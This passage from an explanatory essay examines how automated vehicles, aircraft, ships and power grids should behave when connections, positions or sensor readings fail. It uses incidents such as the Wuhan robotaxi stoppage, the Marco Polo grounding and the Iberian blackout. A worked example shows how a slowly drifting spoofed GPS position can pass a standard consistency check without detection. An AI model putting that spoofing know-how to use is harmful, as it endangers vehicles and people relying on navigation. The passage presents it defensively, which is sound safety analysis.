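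The definition also describes a single vehicle, so the state x_k contains nothing about the ambulance behind it or about 99 other cars doing the same thing. The definition sets no limit on K either, so a policy that takes an hour to reach the shoulder is as valid as one that takes a minute.

The safety constraints in these methods account for other drivers. But the guarantee that a safe way out always exists depends on a strong assumption that people nearby behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that when people don't, the fail-safe manoeuvre might cause a collision. A car that brakes to a halt on an expressway is safe from behind if everyone keeps a legal distance and watches the road, but the rear-end collisions in Wuhan show that some drivers did not, or could not, react in time.

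Zheng and colleagues add that most of these methods assume ideal fault detection, and that current designs rarely connect the formal idea to regulators' definitions of a minimal risk condition. The mathematics does not require X_MRC to be so broad. Designers could exclude live lanes from it, or allow a stop in one for only a few minutes.

### Waiting runs down the battery

The second line of the definition requires the vehicle to remain in a minimal-risk state at every later step. Zheng and colleagues assume that it can. That is nearly true of a parked car with its handbrake on, but a robotaxi waiting in traffic uses power to keep its computers and sensors running.

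On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away. The gridlock was caused by a crowd, not a lost connection, but a car that stops to wait for a connection can also run out of charge and block the road until it is towed.

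Consider a car with 6 kWh left in its battery, whose computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 3 kW. It can stand still for two hours before it dies. If it needs 4 kWh to drive to a charger, though, it has only

(6 − 4) / 3 ≈ 0.67 hours

or 40 minutes before it can no longer get there. After that, somebody will have to tow it, even if the road clears or the network comes back. And once the battery is flat, the car can't creep out of an ambulance's way.

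A car can therefore wait only as long as its charge lasts, which it can estimate. It could switch off whatever it doesn't need, or leave for a side street while it still has enough charge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends accepting a task only with enough energy for both the task and a safe recovery. Before a big fireworks show, that might mean sending cars with low batteries home early.

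### The case for stopping at once

The pictures from Wuhan alone can't show whether the cars should have driven on, because a car may be unable to detect why it lost its connection. A server may have failed, the car's own computer may be failing with the radio as the first part to stop working, or an attacker may have cut the link. In the last two cases, driving on relies on equipment that may no longer be trustworthy, and the company can no longer see what the car is doing or order it to stop.

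A stationary car can't run anyone over, and stopping needs little more than working brakes. Stopping is also easier to test than any manoeuvre that involves changing lanes.

Pulling over can go wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, as Gioino recounts. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. The rule about clearing the lane was sensible, but in this case staying put would have been far better.

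Driving on with an unknown fault is also dangerous for a fleet, since the cars share software. A bad update could damage both the connection and pedestrian detection in a hundred cars at once. Stopping them all would cause a terrible traffic jam, but letting them drive on would be much worse because they could hit people they fail to detect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a machine should not continue a high-risk task unchanged just because the fault has not yet been identified.

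### The case for driving to a safe place

That advice rules out continuing unchanged, but it allows the car to slow down and drive to the nearest place where it isn't in anyone's way, which Zhu thought the Wuhan cars should ideally have done. A Level 4 car must be able to perform its fallback alone, so it should still be able to pull over without the network. A draft Chinese national standard would require much the same, according to ifeng Tech's July article.

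Researchers have shown that vehicles can still control their movement after losing a radio link or external positioning. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Singletary and co-authors (2022) on a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its radio link. The onboard software keeps following the pilot's last commands and changes them only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside its permitted area. Jonasson and co-authors (2020) tested a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel speed and steering angle, for vehicles that have lost all external positioning. A robotaxi that has lost its mobile connection normally has more information than that, because it still has its cameras, its other sensors and a stored map.

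The safer choice also depends on how long help takes to arrive. Suppose a car could either drive to the next exit in three minutes or stop in a live lane until someone fetches it. If help takes two hours, the car stands in the lane for 40 times as long as it would have spent driving, so stopping is safer only if a minute of driving is more than 40 times as dangerous as a minute of standing there. If help takes ten minutes, driving only has to be a little over three times as dangerous per minute for stopping to be safer.

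Both rates are hard to measure, but comparing them narrows the disagreement. If the connection is down and every onboard check passes, it is hard to believe that driving slowly for three minutes is 40 times as dangerous per minute as standing in a fast lane at night. If the car is also moving jerkily, or its cameras give conflicting readings, driving on may well be that dangerous. The choice should therefore depend on other evidence about the car's condition, not on the lost connection alone.

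The argument for driving on assumes that the car can reach a better place to stop. An elevated road may have no shoulder, and the next exit may be several kilometres away. The car may already have passed the best places to stop by the time the connection drops. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between reactive methods, which respond once a vehicle has identified a fault, and proactive methods, which plan for several possible futures before the vehicle knows which one will occur. They find that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively and increasingly use proactive planning for uncertain behaviour by other road users.

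A car can plan proactively for a lost connection. Before it takes the ramp onto an elevated road, it makes one plan with two branches, both of which start with driving up the ramp. If the connection holds, the car continues to its destination, and if the connection drops, it leaves at the next exit using the map it has already stored. If it can't find a workable second branch, it takes another road. The car sometimes has to take a detour, but it never enters a stretch of road that it can't leave by itself.

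### The first stopped car and the fiftieth

Safety engineers usually judge a rule by what happens when one car follows it. After the outage, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr argued that a safe stop may be correct for a single vehicle but still endanger a city's traffic when dozens stop together, as Kim (2026) reported in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*.

A hypothetical city has 500 stretches of main road. Each robotaxi that loses its connection stops on one of them at random. Ten crews retrieve the cars, and each car takes a crew 30 minutes. An ambulance uses 20 of the stretches to reach a patient.

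| Cars stopped at once | Chance that the ambulance meets at least one | Expected pairs of cars on the same stretch | Time until crews clear the last car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0 | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 34% | 0.1 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 87% | 2.5 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 98% | 9.9 | 5 hours |

The third column matters most for traffic. Suppose each stretch has three lanes, each lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 3,000 vehicles an hour want to pass. One stopped car leaves two lanes, which can carry 3,600, so drivers merge and lose a few seconds. A second stopped car in another lane cuts capacity to 1,800, so the queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute, and the retrieval crews have to get through it too.

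The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cars, so 100 cars form about a hundred times as many pairs as ten do. The first car to stop briefly delays other people, but the fiftieth may block a road that the first 49 had left open, and it has to wait behind 40 others for a crew. Wuhan's police helped clear the cars, which may be why the longest reported wait was about two hours rather than five.

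The same number of stops does far less damage when they happen separately. If each of 1,000 cars lost its connection by chance once a month, the fleet would have about 33 stops a day, or 100 every three days. Crews would clear most of the cars within half an hour, and two cars would rarely block the same stretch of road. A company could run its fleet like that for a year, see almost no harm from the rule, and conclude that stopping in lane was safe. Its record would be accurate but would provide very little evidence about the effects of a common-cause failure.

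A car that has lost its connection also can't find out from the company whether other cars have lost theirs. It might infer this from robotaxis standing nearby with their hazard lights on, but most roads will have none in view. So designers have to choose the rule in advance, assuming that every other car may be following it at the same moment. This favours driving to the side of the road wherever the car's own checks pass. Even then, the cars could fill hard shoulders that ambulances use, so a side street or car park is better if one is close.

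### Smith's floor

The standard definition of a minimal risk condition accepts a stop in the current lane. Smith has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He suggests that a car deserves to be called Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. If it just pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he says, Level 3 is arguably the right label.

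The new label would matter because Level 3 relies on a person who can take over, and a robotaxi has none. If a company's cars stopped in live lanes whenever they lost their connection, that would show that its design needed a driver.

The best argument for the floor is that it removes designers' incentive to settle for stopping in the lane. They can currently meet the definition with a brake and a timer, and they get no extra credit for a car that finds its own way to the kerb. In the formal account, Smith's floor excludes most live-lane states from X_MRC. Braking on the spot would no longer satisfy the definition, so designers would have to find a policy that gets the car somewhere better.

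The objection is that sometimes no such policy exists. A car whose steering has failed can only stop where it is, and so can a car boxed in by traffic. If the floor forbade this, the rules would be impossible to follow, or might lead a damaged car to keep driving to look for a compliant place to stop. The comparison with a human driver partly answers this, since a human whose steering failed would stop in the lane too. The rules could also let a car brake in its lane as a last resort but require the company to count that as a failure to reach a minimal risk condition. A lost connection alone would rarely excuse such a stop.

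The comparison leaves some cases unclear. Human drivers do stop in live lanes, to let a passenger out or to look at a map, and they vary widely in how long they would keep driving with a warning light on. A usable minimum standard would need numbers for how long a car may stand in a lane, on what kinds of road and after which faults. Smith also reports that the term could soon become "mitigated risk condition", which sounds even easier to satisfy.

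A minimum standard for each car would not deal with a hundred cars failing at once. Smith and Matt Wansley have separately called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended "break-the-glass" plans for emergencies. After the Wuhan failure, Tech Brew found no widely adopted plan, in China or elsewhere, for all of a city's robotaxis failing together.

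### Machines that can't just stop

Many robots, unlike cars, can't stay upright when their motors are off. A two-wheeled balancing robot needs sensors, computing and motor power many times a second just to stand still. If its weight sits a metre above the axle and it is leaning by 2 degrees when the motors cut out, it will be leaning by about 23 degrees one second later, according to a simple pendulum model. Switching off is a minimal-risk state for this robot only if it has first sat down or leaned on something.

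The robot also has no time to consult a server, since a round trip over a mobile network can take much of that second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore divides the work by urgency. Planning can run remotely and tolerate delay, but balance, braking, load support and the move to a minimal-risk state should run on the machine and keep working without the network. When the connection fails, the robot should give up only the abilities that depend on it.

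When a robot loses its connection, the right response depends on what it is holding. A fixed factory arm can usually freeze. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should put it down first, and one gripping something fragile may need to reduce its force before it lets go. The hardest case is a machine that supports a person. If a robot loses its connection halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, freezing would leave the patient hanging in the air, and letting go would drop them. The robot has to keep moving by itself briefly, usually to lower the patient back onto the bed, before it stops.

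An undiagnosed fault is dangerous here too, because the arm that lowers the patient may be the part that is failing. The survey proposes putting force limits, collision reflexes and brakes under separate local controls that the main software can't override. The robot can then continue for the few seconds it needs, and if its diagnosis is wrong, those controls limit how hard it can push.

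## What should a vehicle do when its position or sensor readings are false?

A car that loses its connection can drive itself to a side street only if it knows where it is and what is around it. To find its position, a vehicle usually starts with satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver that picks up at least four of them calculates its position from how long the signals took to arrive. The signals are so weak when they arrive that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

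Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver has no position to report. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, says jamming makes the receiver "die" and spoofing makes it "lie". Jamming therefore normally produces an explicit fault, while spoofing normally does not. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, reports that crews usually notice jamming at once, but that spoofing sometimes sets off no cockpit warning.

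### How common interference has become

Aircraft in IATA's data-sharing programme recorded 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The recorded rate grew by 43% from 2023 to 2025, while IATA (2026) counted 67% more incident reports of jamming and 193% more of spoofing. Some of the rise in reports may therefore come from more flights or from crews reporting more often. The spoofing figure can't be checked in the same way because IATA is still developing a method to detect spoofing in the recorded data.

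GNSS interference affected roughly 1,100 ships during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Tracking systems showed some of them at airports and one group over a nuclear power plant. Any program with a map can reject a ship's position if it is on land, but a false position half a mile from the true one, still in open water, is much harder to detect.

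GPS jamming can be dangerous even when pilots and controllers know about it. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed near the mountain town of Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The aviation authority had warned pilots beforehand, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. Newsday reported that a controller got the military to stop. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers let the jamming resume shortly before the crash. The jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, according to the Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), but the findings in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* are preliminary and the cause of the crash has not been determined.

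### Four miles off course with "HIGH ACCURACY"

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air A319 flying from London Luton to Bacău, Romania, had both explicit and silent faults on the same approach. Warnings that both GPS receivers had failed appeared several times, according to the notification in BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from France's accident investigators. The navigation system still displayed "HIGH ACCURACY" when the aircraft was about four nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the line to the runway. The label reflects the system's estimate of its error, which is unreliable if the data behind it are false.

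According to the airline's timeline in Desteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, GPS began to degrade at 23:32 UTC. At 23:45, controllers told the crew that radar placed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles from the position on their displays. The displays still looked normal, and the crew continued the approach. Ten minutes later the ground proximity system raised a terrain warning, and the crew climbed away and landed safely on a second attempt.

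The airline's internal inquiry blamed spoofing, but Romania's aviation safety authority opened a separate investigation and makes the final determination. The inquiry also listed tired pilots, a check flight that added to their workload, and high trust in GPS. For ten minutes, a radar that didn't use their GPS gave the crew good evidence that the displayed position was wrong, but they broke off only after a terrain warning.

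### Checking a fix against the vehicle's own motion

The controllers had compared two positions obtained in different ways. A vehicle can make a similar comparison many times a minute, using motion sensors such as accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel sensors. The usual method has four steps.

1. Predict the position. The vehicle takes its last estimate and adds the movement that its motion sensors have measured since then. The prediction has a variance P, the square of its typical error.
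2. Subtract the prediction from the satellite fix to get a difference ν. The fix has its own variance, R.
3. Divide the squared difference by the variance that the difference should have. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

   d² = ν² / (P + R)

4. Reject the fix if d² is above a threshold. With bell-shaped errors and no fault, d² exceeds 6.63 in 1% of checks.

For example, a car might predict its sideways position on a road with a typical error of 2 metres (P = 4) and receive a fix with a typical error of 3 metres (R = 9). If the two differ by 4 metres, the result is 16/13 ≈ 1.2, and the car accepts the fix. If a spoofer suddenly shifts the position by 15 metres, the result is 225/13 ≈ 17.3, and the car rejects it. The car rejects any fix that differs from the prediction by more than about 9.3 metres.

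A higher threshold rejects fewer good fixes but lets more false ones through. At one check a second, a threshold of 6.63 rejects about 36 good fixes an hour. Raising it to 10.83 cuts that to fewer than four, but a false fix can then be almost 12 metres from the prediction and still pass.

A patient spoofer doesn't need to beat the threshold. When the car accepts a fix, it moves its estimate part of the way towards it, by the fraction P/(P + R), which is 4/13 or about 31% here. Suppose the false position starts at the true one and then slides sideways by half a metre every second. Ignoring random noise, this is what happens:

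| Seconds since the drift began | Error in the false fix | Difference from the prediction | d² | Error in the car's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.02 | 0.2 m |
| 10 | 5 m | 1.6 m | 0.19 | 3.9 m |
| 60 | 30 m | 1.6 m | 0.20 | 28.9 m |

A single jump of 30 metres would have scored 69. The slow drift never scores above about 0.2, because each new fix is compared with a prediction that earlier false fixes have already pulled off course. The difference between the fix and the prediction settles at the drift per second divided by the 31%, so with these numbers the false position could drift by almost 3 metres a second without crossing the threshold.

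A prediction that ignored the satellites altogether would expose the half-metre drift after about 40 seconds. But motion sensors accumulate errors too, so a slower drift goes unnoticed for longer and produces a larger position error before it is caught. On the same assumptions, a drift of 10 centimetres a second would go unnoticed for nearly 14 minutes, and by then the position would be over 80 metres out.

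A vehicle needs a position reference that a spoofer can't alter. A robotaxi with a detailed map can match what its cameras and lasers detect to the buildings and kerbs on the map. IATA advises pilots to compare their position with radio beacons, motion sensors and what they can see, and to check it with controllers before they start troubleshooting. These other references can also be wrong. In August 2026, the crew of a French Bee A350 lost GPS to jamming over the Red Sea, got unreliable distances from radio beacons during the descent, and landed by eye, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee*.

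Several screens that agree are not separate pieces of evidence if they all rely on the same sensor. In 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, on the Great Barrier Reef, after one of its three GPS units began giving a false position. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that everything on the bridge agreed because that unit supplied the chart display, the radars and the ship's tracking transmitter.

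### Three hours on a prediction

Once a vehicle has rejected the satellite fix, it must rely on its own prediction of its position, a method sailors call dead reckoning. The error in that prediction grows until the vehicle gets a good fix. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases in which receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

The ferry Marco Polo sailed on dead reckoning for over three hours on 22 October 2023 and ran aground twice off southern Sweden. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), a software fault, not interference, set the date in one of the ship's two GPS receivers back to March 2004 just before 2 AM. The electronic chart and the radars rejected that receiver's signal, alarms sounded, and the chart switched to dead reckoning, all as designed.

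The alarms came during a change of watch. The departing officer knew the receiver had lost its position and assumed his replacement knew too. The crew acknowledged every alarm and did nothing else. The chart then kept showing the ship on its planned route, with only a small marking in a sidebar to indicate the problem.

The chart's estimate of the sideways drift was wrong by four or five degrees. At 17 knots for two hours, that adds up to between 2.4 and 3 nautical miles, and the planned route cleared the island of Hanö by 0.8 miles. The ship passed the wrong side of the island and hit a shoal at 5:13 AM. The master came to the bridge, saw that the chart showed the ship on its route, and carried on. Eleven minutes later the ship ran aground and stayed there. An hour after that, he told the rescue centre that the ship was in water 30 metres deep, though the centre's tracking system showed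 it on a shoal. Between 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked out.

The rescue centre had the right position because the ship's second GPS receiver had worked all night and was feeding the tracking transmitter. A switch at the back of the bridge would have connected that receiver to the chart. The echo sounder, which measures depth, was switched off.

The investigators blamed the crew's reliance on a single method and inadequate procedures for navigating after a loss of GPS. That seems right, but the display made the mistake easy. It showed an estimated position in the same place and form as a measured one, which turned an explicit fault back into a silent one. If the software had allowed for the drift being wrong by three degrees either way, it could have drawn a band of possible positions that widened by 0.9 nautical miles on each side every hour. The band would have covered the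 island of Hanö well before the ship reached it.

### Trusting too long, and handing over too abruptly

Two older aviation disasters show the opposite ways of getting this wrong. Neither involved machine learning.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found in its final report that MCAS relied on a single angle sensor, although the aircraft carried two. MCAS acted on the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and could push the nose down again each time the pilots raised it. Five months later, MCAS again acted on a false reading and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

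The consistency check from earlier would have caught this easily. If each sensor is typically off by one degree, the difference between them has a variance of 2, so a gap of 21 degrees scores 441/2 ≈ 220. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but that wasn't necessary here because the aircraft could fly without MCAS. Boeing's redesign compares the sensors and keeps MCAS off when they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up.

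On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The aircraft compared its sensors, and when the readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The recorded airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute. BEA's final report on the accident (2012) describes a startled crew who had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

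A plausibility check made things worse. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. The designers had presumably never expected the aircraft to fly that slowly, so the check rejected accurate readings.

MCAS relied on one reading for too long. The A330 was right to stop relying on its airspeed readings, but it then left all the flying to two pilots at a very bad moment. Pilots have a standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to set a known nose angle and engine power and leave them there. Perhaps the autopilot should have done this itself for a minute and told the crew why. However, an autopilot needs airspeed to judge how strongly to move the controls, and one that keeps flying on doubtful data risks repeating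 MCAS's mistake. It would have to hold the nose angle and power without using airspeed at all, and only for a limited time.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with handovers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator's main jobs become watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people can't watch a machine effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening, and their manual skills fade without practice. The machine is also most likely to fail when conditions are unusual, so the person who takes over needs more skill than someone who does the task every day.

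Better automation makes the problem worse, because people get less practice when handovers are rarer. Simulator training helps, and Dan Air ordered extra sessions on spoofing after Bacău, but training can only cover failures that somebody has thought of.

Bainbridge also argued against graceful degradation, which engineers now generally consider a virtue. An automatic system that compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is too large to control, so she wanted machines to "fail obviously". The Marco Polo case supports her, because the ship's chart degraded so smoothly that nobody noticed. On Air France 447, however, the failure was obvious and the crew still lost control. A system can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if it gives up its functions gradually, announces each loss clearly, and keeps announcing it after someone silences the alarm.

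### Driving with a missing camera or laser scanner

In automated cars, a neural network usually has to cope with a lost sensor. Many designs combine camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, into a single overhead view and then detect cars and pedestrians in it. A network trained only on complete data can come to depend on having both sensors, and may fail badly when one is missing.

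Researchers have tried to prepare vehicles for sensor failure by removing sensors during training. *MetaBEV* (Ge and colleagues, 2023) trained a network that sometimes received only camera images or only lidar, and tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Without lidar, the network scored 35.5 points higher on nuScenes' 100-point detection scale than BEVFusion, a well-known design that lacked this training. Without cameras, it still scored 69.2. *UniBEV* (Shiming Wang and colleagues, 2024) also dropped sensors in training. Its average precision had a mean of 52.5% over three conditions (both sensors, lidar only and cameras only), compared with 48.7% for MetaBEV and 43.5% for BEVFusion.

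More recent work covers a wider range of faults. *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park et al., 2025) describes a detector with three parallel branches, one for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. For each possible object, a router picks a branch according to the quality of the data. The detector outperformed earlier ones when cameras dropped out, lenses were blocked, or lidar lost some of its beams or part of its field of view. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie et al., 2025) reports tests of 33 models on corrupted camera images, including cases with dead cameras and lost frames. Models that used a longer history of images were more robust, presumably because earlier frames filled some of the gaps.

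Training with missing sensors therefore seems to help, but these comparisons change the network's design as well as its training, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. The tests also use recorded drives, so they measure whether the network detects a pedestrian but not whether the car would brake or swerve. And a network trained to work without a camera may not recognise when a camera's images are false. If a camera freezes for half a second in a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the image still looks perfect, but the car has moved 7.5 metres since it was taken. Checking whether the image stays exactly the same while the wheels are turning works better here than more training.

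An overall score can also stay high when a car can no longer sense what is in one direction. Ferreira and Fallahi require a design to pass a separate test for each direction around the vehicle. Suppose a car has three forward sensors and one facing the left rear, each supplying 0.8 of what it needs. By their rule for combining sensors, losing the rear one lowers the overall score only from 0.998 to 0.992, but the score for the left rear falls from 0.8 to zero. The car could reasonably keep driving forwards at a moderate speed, but it shouldn't change lanes to the left.

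### Acting before anyone knows which reading is right

Reactive methods can't start until the vehicle has identified the fault, which can take minutes if the fault is silent. A proactive planner can act before then. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a car that can't tell whether a neighbouring car will cut in drives in a way that suits both cases. It commits to one case only when the evidence for it is strong, such as when the probability of that case passes 0.95.

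The same approach suits a disputed position. At Bacău, the aircraft was either where its displays showed it or about 3.5 miles away, where the radar showed it. Continuing the descent was safe only if the displays were right, while climbing was safe in both cases, though it used some fuel and added 25 minutes. The terrain warning could also have been false, since IATA lists both false and missing terrain alerts among the effects of interference, but the crew could obey it without knowing whether it was correct. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that when interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026, the pilots likewise climbed, switched to another runway and approach direction, and still landed on time.

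Sometimes no single action is safe in every situation the vehicle might be in. In a narrow channel between reefs, a turn that is safe from one possible position may wreck the ship from another. Slowing down gives the ship more time to get an independent reading, such as the depth or a bearing on a lighthouse. A robotaxi can also slow down and, unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop if it isn't in a lane with moving traffic.

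If the vehicle does hand over control, the person needs to know which reading is in doubt and what is safe to do in the meantime. The crew at Bacău had been given the figures for the mismatch and still flew on for ten minutes. In July, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its guidance on interference. The equivalent for an automated vehicle would be a message such as "GPS position unreliable, holding speed and heading, check radar", which stays on the screen until a good position returns.

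## What should AI do in a power grid that is losing measurements and communications?

Unlike the crew at Bacău, who could climb away and try again, a power grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Engineers divide grid control into tasks by speed, and what an AI system should do when measurements or communications fail depends on which of these tasks it performs.

### Control at three speeds

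The fastest layer consists of relays, devices in substations and power plants that measure current, voltage or frequency locally and open a circuit breaker when a reading passes a set limit. Most act within a fraction of a second. In automatic load shedding, relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, to save the rest of the grid. Neither function needs a communications network, so both keep working when communications fail.

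Control-room dispatch takes minutes. Software assembles a picture of the grid from remote measurements, and dispatchers use it to adjust power plants and switch lines. They lose that picture when communications fail. Planning, such as tomorrow's generation schedule or next year's maintenance, takes hours or longer and can usually wait for the data to come back.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The document lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of industrial control. At the fastest level, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At higher levels, models warn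 operators of failing equipment, predict maintenance and recommend actions. Language models mostly work on business networks, with data that staff have exported. Most of these uses therefore give advice, and only small local models act automatically. However, the list covers all kinds of industry and gives no figures for how many electricity companies use AI in these ways.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how an AI assistant could help a control room manage overloaded lines, a task the paper classes as high-risk. A dispatcher reviews the grid every five minutes. The assistant recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and the dispatcher accepts it, asks for an explanation or looks for an alternative. The design comes from an EU-funded research project and is not in daily use.

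### How long a grid can wait

European grids run at 50 Hz, and their large generators spin in step with that frequency. If a power plant fails, the remaining generators supply the missing power from the energy stored in their own rotation, and they slow down. Engineers describe the stored energy by the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which it could supply the grid's full load. Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a generator that loses 1% of its speed releases about 2% of its energy. This gives the initial rate at which the frequency falls:

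rate = ΔP · f / (2H)

Here ΔP is the missing power as a share of the load and f is the frequency. With a 10% deficit and H = 4 seconds, the rate is

0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second

so the frequency drops by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, that is about where automatic load shedding starts.

| Power deficit | Time to fall 1 Hz, H = 4 s | Time to fall 1 Hz, H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
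| 2% | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 5% | 3.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 10% | 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 20% | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

These times assume that nothing else responds. Other generators do respond, but European rules allow their automatic reserves two seconds to start and up to 30 seconds to deliver in full. After a 10% loss, the frequency could fall by 1 Hz before the slowest reserves started.

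The decision to disconnect customers therefore can't wait for a person. Even someone who reads an alarm and confirms the action within ten seconds is more than eight seconds too late when the deficit is 10%. A remote model that needs half a second for the round trip and half a second to compute would be just fast enough for a 10% deficit but too slow for a 20% one, and it would fail whenever the network did. Relays that cut off a short circuit can't wait for a person or a remote model either. Decisions about how to reroute power or which district to reconnect first can wait minutes, which leaves time for a model's advice and a dispatcher's judgement.

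AI can still help the relays, the fastest layer, by planning in advance. For example, a model could recommend which districts the relays should disconnect first the next day, and engineers could check the list that night.

Relays can act alone because frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid. A relay in one city can detect the failure of a power plant hundreds of kilometres away. Voltage differs from place to place, so a relay's voltage measurement reflects only nearby conditions.

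### Twenty-one seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026. The times below come from that report, the panel's press briefing, and Power Magazine's analysis of the report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
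|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice, and operators damp the oscillations |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly in many places |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
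| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That was 21 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected.

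The panel found no single cause, and none of the factors listed in its official summary, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, involves AI. The central problem was voltage, which depends on reactive power, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it has the opposite effect. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose above the next plant's limit. Protection settings also disconnected some plants too early, and several conventional power plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

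Before the collapse, operators did what their procedures recommended for oscillations. According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a set of slides by a power engineer at Imperial College London, they reduced exports and reconnected lines, including ten at 400 kV. Both measures worked against the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb.

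Load shedding then made the voltage problem worse. It was a well-tested fallback for a different kind of emergency, and the relays disconnected customers when frequency fell, as designed. Bialek explains that those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further and more plants disconnected. By Kaschnitz's timing, the grid was already lost a second before the load shedding, so load shedding didn't cause the blackout.

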